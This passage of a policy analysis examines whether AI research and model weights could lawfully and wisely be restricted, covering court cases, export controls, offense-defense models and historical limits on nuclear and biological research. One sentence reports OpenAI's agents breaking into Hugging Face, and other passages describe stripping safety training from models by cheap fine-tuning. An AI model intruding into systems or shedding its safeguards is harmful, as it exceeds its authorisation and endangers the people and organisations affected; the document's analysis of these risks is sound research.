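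A few weeks later, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in California took a different view. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it with a paper. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment, which protects free expression. In December, she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of the federal appeal court in San Francisco agreed in 1999, by two votes to one, mainly because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper review by a court.

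*Bernstein* did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did. The appeal court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case again. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

*Junger v. Daley* set a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to put encryption programs online. Officials told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained the programs. In April 2000, the federal appeal court for the region held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges must consider what the code does when it runs, and that national security might justify controls. It sent the case back to the lower court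 without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

A year later, another appeal court agreed that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it. A government could therefore argue for keeping the university group's code off the internet, but it would need more than the fear that somebody might learn from the code. It would have a stronger case against releasing the model's weights, because billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read look less like an exchange of ideas.

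These cases suggest that a publication rule would need a narrow subject, a quick decision and an appeal to a judge to survive in an American court. Article VIII's limits on publishing and teaching would have difficulty meeting the first requirement, because they cover so much and can change. Putting the rule in a treaty would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot free the government from the Constitution's limits.

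### What export law leaves alone

American export law now avoids most of these disputes by exempting research that people intend to publish. Under a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any such research it needs to keep secret. Today's export rules define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

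Under this test, the university group's method is exempt as long as the group means to publish it, however much it might help a hostile government. If the group became worried and decided to keep the method secret, it could lose the exemption, which gives cautious researchers a reason to publish. Without the exemption, sharing the method with a foreign student in the group's own laboratory might count as an export, which would need a licence if the technology was on the control list.

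The Biden administration followed the same approach in January 2025, when it announced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply.

China has now proposed something similar. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to a company that installs a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to one that lets foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified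 licensing. One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The two countries whose agreement MIRI needs most have each drafted controls on AI that do not cover published work. Article VIII would require them to treat a published paper on cheaper training as one of the main dangers. China could make this change more easily. Its constitution guarantees freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws that violate that guarantee.

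### Publishing research and doing it

A ban on doing an experiment is easier to defend in an American court than a ban on writing about it. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do research. American law already makes it a crime to possess certain dangerous germs without registering, even for a scientist who plans to publish everything. The germs are dangerous whether or not anyone learns from them, and the scientist is still free to write about them.

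Some lawyers think the Constitution should protect experiments too. The legal scholar John Robertson argued in the 1970s that freedom to publish means little if the government can stop scientists from finding anything out. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 2011, when it remarked in a case about the sale of doctors' prescription records that creating and spreading information are both speech. Still, when a limit on conduct also restricts speech, courts generally accept it if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than necessary.

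MIRI's ceiling on computation would probably pass that test. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP uses a lot of hardware and produces a system that might itself be dangerous, so a government could say it was regulating the machine. Banning the university group's small trial at 10²¹ FLOP would be harder to justify. A model of that size threatens nobody, so the only reason to stop the trial would be that the group might learn how to train AI with less computation. A judge might well conclude that the purpose was to suppress an idea. The government would do better to restrict what people build with the method, though MIRI thinks that approach will fail.

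European law gives researchers a different kind of protection, which covers experiments as well as papers. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and governments must respect academic freedom. Legislators may still limit this freedom by law if the limits are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. The Charter itself prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so the freedom it grants does not cover everything a scientist might try.

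Germany gives research stronger formal protection. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, declares research and teaching free and gives parliament no general power to restrict them. Only another constitutional value, such as human life or dignity, can justify a limit. Even so, destructive research on human embryos has been a crime in Germany since 1991, punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2010, the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of test fields that researchers feared would help vandals find the sites. The court held that parliament has a special duty of care when scientists cannot yet determine a technology's long-term effects.

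That reasoning would help a government that wanted to ban research into superintelligence, since experts disagree widely about the danger. It would help less in defending Article VIII as a whole, because a German court would ask whether a milder rule could protect people equally well. A professor with a small, harmless experiment could point to licensing, secure laboratories or limits on computation as alternatives.

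Researchers in Britain would have less protection. Parliament could pass ControlAI's draft even if judges thought it violated the right to free expression. The courts could declare the law incompatible with human rights, but it would stay in force until ministers or Parliament changed it.

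## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A limit on publication could hold up in court and still make people less safe, because the people who protect hospitals and power grids also read research. The offense-defense balance of a piece of knowledge is whether it does more to help people cause harm or prevent it. This balance differs between fields, and in AI it also depends on whether a developer publishes a method or releases a model.

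### What tips the balance

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication gives attackers little if they would have found the result themselves or heard it from other attackers, or if they lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the result but not to discover it.

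Who publication helps depends on what a team releases. The university group's paper on cheaper training would mainly help organisations with their own engineers and chips, whereas the group's model weights would help almost anyone.

Defenders may also know the result already. If they don't, publication can warn them of a danger or give them an idea for a defence. But an effective defence has to be possible, somebody has to build it, and it has to reach everyone at risk.

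Software does well on all these counts, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because a centrifuge design published in the 1960s would have helped a country make a bomb but wouldn't have helped it build better shelters.

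Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and developers can't patch that habit as they would a software flaw.

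Software that detects AI-generated material may not help much either. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for it. When they removed the articles it caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest until they retrained it on many new examples. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for a conference or a funder, which can set a rule for many teams. It is less convincing for a group that knows a rival will publish next month, since its silence would delay attackers by only a month.

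Their analysis leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and better medicine, so it cannot settle by itself whether to publish. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse, though they suggest extending it to careless users. It would need that extension to cover MIRI's fear, in which the dangerous reader is a well-meaning developer and the missing defence is a way to control superintelligence. If MIRI is right, the university group's paper is more like the centrifuge design than a report of a software flaw.

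### How the time to fix changes the answer

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. If she publishes it, criminals need five days to turn her report into an attack, and then break into one hospital a day until every hospital has the fix. If that happens *F* days after publication, publication leads to *F* − 5 break-ins.

If she says nothing, there is a 25% chance that criminals find the flaw anyway. In that case they attack for 60 days before anyone notices, and the fix then takes another *F* days. The expected number of break-ins is 0.25 × (60 + *F*).

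| Time to fix | Break-ins if she publishes | Expected break-ins if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 | 18.5 |
| 27 days | 22 | 21.8 |
| 90 days | 85 | 37.5 |

She should publish if the fix takes less than about 27 days and stay silent if it takes longer. If the chance that criminals find the flaw themselves rises to 50%, the cutoff moves to 70 days. If they are certain to find it, publishing is better however long the fix takes.

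The researcher can also warn the manufacturer privately before publishing. If the 90-day fix is mostly ready when she publishes and needs only 14 more days to reach the hospitals, publication leads to nine break-ins instead of 85. Criminals might find the flaw during the wait, but the risk is usually worth taking, and security researchers commonly work this way. Private warnings are much less useful when nobody can make a fix, or when thousands of separate organisations would each have to make their own.

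### Software flaws in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. The number disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in The Record (Greig, 2026). By mid-November, the year's entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026).

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The rate for flaws found with AI was similar, at 14 out of 1,061.

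The percentage would fall even if attacks stayed constant, because AI is adding so many flaws to the total, so the fall does not prove that defenders are winning. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide, but the two main sources disagree about whether it is rising. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found no such acceleration. It counts roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2025 and 2024. The two organisations count different things, and neither measures the number of victims.

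Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI, but only 126 had become published CVEs by July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, and others may be waiting for a patch, so the gap does not show how many flaws remain unfixed.

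AI also helps attackers use what defenders publish. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then target anyone who has not installed it. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI for this more than for finding new flaws. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

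In the hospital example, faster attacks strengthen the case for silence. If criminals need no time to use the report, the turning point falls from 27 days to 20. But AI also makes criminals more likely to find the flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for publishing. In May, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, Google said it had stopped a planned mass attack that used a previously unknown flaw, and that it believed the criminals had developed the attack with AI. The net effect depends on how much AI shortens the time needed to fix a flaw, which varies between a large software company and a volunteer who maintains a free program.

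### Open weights and the months of warning

Attackers cannot use a published flaw against anyone who has installed the patch for it. But a model that can find flaws will go on finding others, so the case for publishing flaws does not automatically extend to releasing models.

Defenders get some warning, because closed models usually gain new abilities before open ones do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore have roughly four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

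Open models can also be cheap. On AISI's simulated company networks, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open but weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, AISI had only a few of these networks, none with active defenders. It warned that it could not tell from the results whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April.

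GLM-5.2 also helped the defenders after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards flagged the attackers' commands as dangerous and blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. This is only one case, and a commercial service that could quickly approve genuine defenders might have worked just as well.

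### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this dispute mathematically. A developer already has a powerful AI system and must decide whether to release its weights. If it withholds them, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute. They might steal one, build one or use a foreign release. Defenders will look for one too. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant average rate, λ per year, independently of the other. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and releasing the weights adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to what the group can do by then, where *q* is how useful the system is to it.

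The table shows the gains after one year in three cases. The first uses Commey's baseline rates and assumes the system is equally useful to both sides.

| Case | Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Defenders' average wait | Attackers' gain from release | Defenders' gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
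| Attackers are faster, but the system is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, withholding the weights mostly hurts defenders, since many attackers would soon have had a substitute anyway. Withholding them mostly hurts attackers in the second case, because defenders need the release less, and in the third, because attackers can do much more with it. Casual criminals who could not find a substitute gain almost the full value of the release in every case.

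Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the weights first and publish them later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, keeping the weights private is third, and immediate release with few safeguards is last. When Commey varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders the weights first in 31%, keeping the weights private in 18%, and immediate release with few safeguards in 7%.

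Those percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Keeping the weights private won in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. It also won far more often when casual misuse was high, in 38% of the combinations with the most casual misuse compared with 2.5% of those with the least.

A head start helps only if defenders use it quickly. If they take two years on average to put protections in place and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it forever would barely improve the odds, because attackers would usually still find a substitute before the protections were in place.

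Two of Commey's assumptions matter most here. The first is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But a Chinese company may release a comparable model to everyone on the same day, giving neither side a head start. The second is that irreversible harm is only moderately severe. MIRI would rate it so severe that no benefit to defenders could make up for it, and in Commey's model, severe enough harm makes keeping weights private better than releasing them, however fast attackers find substitutes. The model cannot test whether MIRI's estimate of the danger is right.

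### Would restrictions drive users elsewhere?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights may move the danger to places where nobody can watch it. Gomes assumes that people who lose access to open models will still want them, and that no single country can stop digital files from spreading. Some users would then turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or providers with weaker rules, while others would depend on foreign companies. According to research Gomes cites, only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips AI needs, so open models are one of the few ways for many poorer countries to run AI under their own control.

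People evade restrictions on AI, but that doesn't show that restrictions increase the total danger. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, but nobody can tell from this case how many chips the controls kept out. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. However, pasting a document into a banned chatbot is much less dangerous than building a weapon.

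Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. However, a company keeps some control over a model it hosts.

Gomes would prefer to build checks into AI chips and leave model weights open. He accepts that older chips would lack the checks for years, and that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. His conclusion would therefore be wrong wherever a restriction stops more dangerous users than it drives into secret use, and nobody has counted either group.

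### Opening models by degrees

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tying each model's release to evidence of its safety. Most models could stay open. More dangerous models with a clear scientific use would be available only to vetted researchers, through a form of managed access, or in protected environments where people could experiment without seeing the weights. Some models might never become safe enough to release.

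The proposal assumes that testers can recognise a dangerous model before release and that developers everywhere will follow similar standards. Özcan and colleagues describe a case that weakens the second assumption. In 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to its closed Opus 4 model because the model might help people make weapons. Yet DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on a general index of AI ability. R1 may still have been safer, because general ability is not the same as danger. But if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's protections did little to keep help with weapons from anyone who could download R1.

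Testing before release is especially important for open models because a mistake can't be undone. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that no existing method guarantees safety. A user can remove ordinary safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

AISI considers two measures among the most important. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In an experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later, with no significant loss of performance elsewhere. However, a user can still give the model the missing information. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed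 to write one.

The other measure is to give auditors full access to the model before release, so that they can retrain it for harmful purposes and see how dangerous it becomes. This tests an open model much better than asking it dangerous questions and recording its refusals, because criminals will be able to retrain it too. The auditors can still miss methods that somebody invents later.

### Biology, where fixes take longer

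A vaccine or treatment for a new disease takes much longer to develop than a software patch. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, and the publication made it possible. But there is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of work. Publishing a genome during an outbreak helps defenders because the virus is already spreading, whereas publishing a way to make a new virus may give them nothing they can use in time.

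AI could make such knowledge easier to find, as in the 2022 experiment that used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. Experts disagree about how urgent the biological danger is. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took considerable expertise, but RAND, which studied general language models, was more worried about how quickly these models were improving.

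The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them while attempting tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

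The trial shows why written tests can mislead. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models beat its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some biology and chemistry questions. Yet in the trial, advice from models of that period did not make many novices competent in the laboratory. Some of a biologist's knowledge is manual skill, and a beginner may not notice the mistakes she needs to ask about.

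But the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a large difference in completion. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also did not test people with some laboratory training, who are more likely to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

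The trial also can't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Better models might explain a procedure more clearly or spot mistakes in a photograph of an experiment. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with new models and include people with different levels of training. If they waited until after an open release, a bad result would come too late to withdraw the model.

### What nobody has measured

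The case for openness is strongest for a software flaw that criminals are likely to find anyway and that the manufacturer can fix quickly. It is weakest, on security grounds, for instructions that help people make something against which there is no good defence. Open models are harder to judge because the same download can help both a hospital's security staff and a gang trying to break into its systems.

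Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need to know before releasing a model, and nobody has measured any of them well:

- how long sophisticated attackers would take to find a substitute;
- how long defenders would take, and what it would cost them;
- how quickly defenders turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers could act only because the model was public, and how much harm they would do;
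- how much extra protection a wider group of defenders would produce;
- how often a closed model's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, and for how long.

Some of these would be fairly easy to study. Companies could record how often they refuse requests from security teams and how long an appeal takes. Researchers could also record when people first put an open model to practical use, which may be long after its release. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital that downloads the weights probably cannot use them.

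It is uncertain whether publishing the university group's training method would help attackers or defenders more. Cheaper training would let more of both build their own models, and the paper would not contain a fix for anything. The group could give defenders a head start by training a model for them before it published. Whether that helped would depend on how soon another laboratory found the method, which the group could not know.

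## What past restrictions on research achieved and cost

Governments and scientists have been limiting work on nuclear weapons, germs and genes for more than 80 years, and their experience gives some idea of how long secrecy can delay others. Economists have also measured how a few such limits affected the output of ordinary researchers.

### Nuclear secrecy

Physicists began keeping secrets before the law required it. From 1940, American journals held back papers on nuclear fission at the request of a committee of scientists. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

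The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, with its "born secret" rule, came too late to protect the first design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Even with the design, they needed four years, largely because they had to produce the plutonium.

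The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 delayed Britain's nuclear weapons program, even though Britain was an ally. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but the Act cut them off from American results, and Britain did not test its own bomb until October 1952. The Act also kept private companies from owning nuclear reactors until Congress rewrote it in 1954.

By the 1960s, secrecy about basic bomb design was no longer much of an obstacle. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets, and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to make any plutonium or enriched uranium, the step that stops most countries.

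Secrecy about how to make those materials lasted longer. In 1960, the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research on centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch contractor, took the designs home to Pakistan. So the restriction kept the research secret for perhaps 15 years.

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Treaties, alliances and expense all helped keep the number down, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to secrecy.

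### The recombinant-DNA pause

In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, into bacteria that might be able to live in people.

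No government ordered the pause, and there is no well-documented case of an academic laboratory breaking it. But nobody was checking whether laboratories complied, and Soviet military biologists were setting up a secret programme at the time.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which scientists then had to create. In June 1976, NIH turned the conclusions into rules for the researchers it funded. A few places added their own scrutiny, including a citizens' review in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the experiments that Berg's group had wanted to stop were therefore allowed under controls,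 after a delay of seven months to two years.

The rules were inconvenient, and at least one group broke them. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again.

The rules also affected who first made human insulin in bacteria. Experiments with human genes required very secure laboratories, so in 1978 a Harvard team took its work to Porton Down, the British centre for defence against germ warfare, where it failed because rat DNA had contaminated its samples. Genentech, then a tiny company, succeeded first. It had avoided the laboratory requirement by building the gene from chemicals, because the rules did not treat a gene made that way as human DNA. The rules therefore did not keep insulin from patients, though they might have if the chemical route had been harder. NIH began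 relaxing them within three years, once experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

### A treaty that one of its sponsors broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It does not mention research, has no inspectors, and lets countries keep deadly germs for protective or other peaceful purposes.

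The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and appears to have complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate the treaty, expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus at dozens of sites.

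In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He later led the investigation that disproved it. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

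The Biological Weapons Convention did little harm to peaceful research because it permitted nearly all of it. This also made the treaty easy to evade, since a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine needs much the same staff and equipment as one that grows it to fill a bomb. There is no sign that the treaty slowed the Soviet programme, and it may have increased the programme's military value by disarming the other side.

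### Pauses in research on dangerous viruses

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

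The pause lasted about a year and seems to have held. Few laboratories could do the work, so 39 signatures covered most of the field. The pause gave scientists time to argue about safety rules, but it did not keep the results secret. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and both had appeared in full by the end of June, so anyone who wanted the method could read it after six months.

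The American government began a pause of its own in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make the viruses behind flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists already funded for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. Some of these projects adapted the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines, work that few people had wanted to stop. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

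President Trump issued a stricter order in May 2025. It ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that he considered badly supervised, and suspended that support in the United States until officials had written a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The new policy was due within 120 days but came out only in July 2026, with the funding ban described at the start. For over a year, researchers had to work out for themselves which ordinary experiments might count as dangerous.

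All these American measures depend heavily on federal money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* notes that NIH's biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that receive federal funding, although a growing share of the research is privately funded.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things build their proteins and genes almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists feared that immune systems would not recognise it, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants.

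They asked researchers not to make such an organism, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards one themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

By 2026 nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the restraint still depended mainly on scientists and funders choosing to observe it. Scientists have given up little by observing it so far, but it has not been seriously tested, since the 2024 group thought the first mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. Researchers now disagree about whether to restrict earlier steps, such as building a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists make longer-lasting drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. MIRI likewise has to decide how many steps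 before superintelligence a ban should begin.

### Stem cells: what limits on funding did

In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. States, companies and donors could still pay for work on new lines.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect on American science. They counted how often American and foreign researchers cited 16 landmark papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 but faced no new restriction. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

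In 2002 and 2003, American follow-on research was 59% lower, relative to foreign research, than the comparison predicted. The gap narrowed to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The average fall was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other institutions. The leading universities then almost fully recovered. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem cell institute by 2006, and several of its professors kept a separate laboratory for work that federal money could not support. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

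The policy may not have caused all of the decline. The decline began in 2001, too early for a decision made that August to explain most of it, and Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have deterred researchers. Several other countries were also increasing their support for the field, which would widen the gap even if American scientists had produced as much as before. And because the method follows citations to older papers, it misses new lines of research that don't cite them.

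The limits most affected institutions that had no other source of funding. Refusing grants for AI research would likewise affect universities far more than companies.

### The price of working with listed germs

A 1996 law required the US health department to list dangerous germs and toxins and control their transfer between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress limited who could have access to the listed germs and toxins and tightened oversight, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts.

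Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, searched the scientific literature for signs that the laws had harmed research on anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers rose after 2002 because funding had risen, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But each paper cost more. *Pathogen Security* gives the figures, along with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

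| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues put the overall increase in the cost of research on the listed germs at between twofold and fivefold, but *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive. If costs for the listed germs would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra increase would be about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even that increase can't all be attributed to the rules. *Pathogen Security* notes that the comparison ignores changes in the kind of research scientists were doing. A sudden rise in funding also pays for new buildings and for newcomers to the field, who take years to publish.

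One count of what the rules prevented comes from the Federation of American Scientists, which reports that the regulator refused 60 requests to carry out especially risky experiments between 2006 and 2013. All 60 would have made a listed germ or toxin-producing organism resistant to drugs in a way that could make disease harder to control. Nobody knows whether any of them would have led to an outbreak, but a reader who thinks even one might have will probably find the higher cost of anthrax papers acceptable.

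### Secret patents

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, with penalties of up to two years in prison. It issued these orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, on subjects such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders at once. Most of the few hundred that remained concerned nuclear energy.

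*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares long and short periods of secrecy, using the sudden end of wartime patent secrecy in 1945. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only months. Gross measured each group against open patents of the same type and year. Among companies without wartime research contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to attract a later citation. The difference appeared mainly in follow-on inventions three or four years later, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-on work without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

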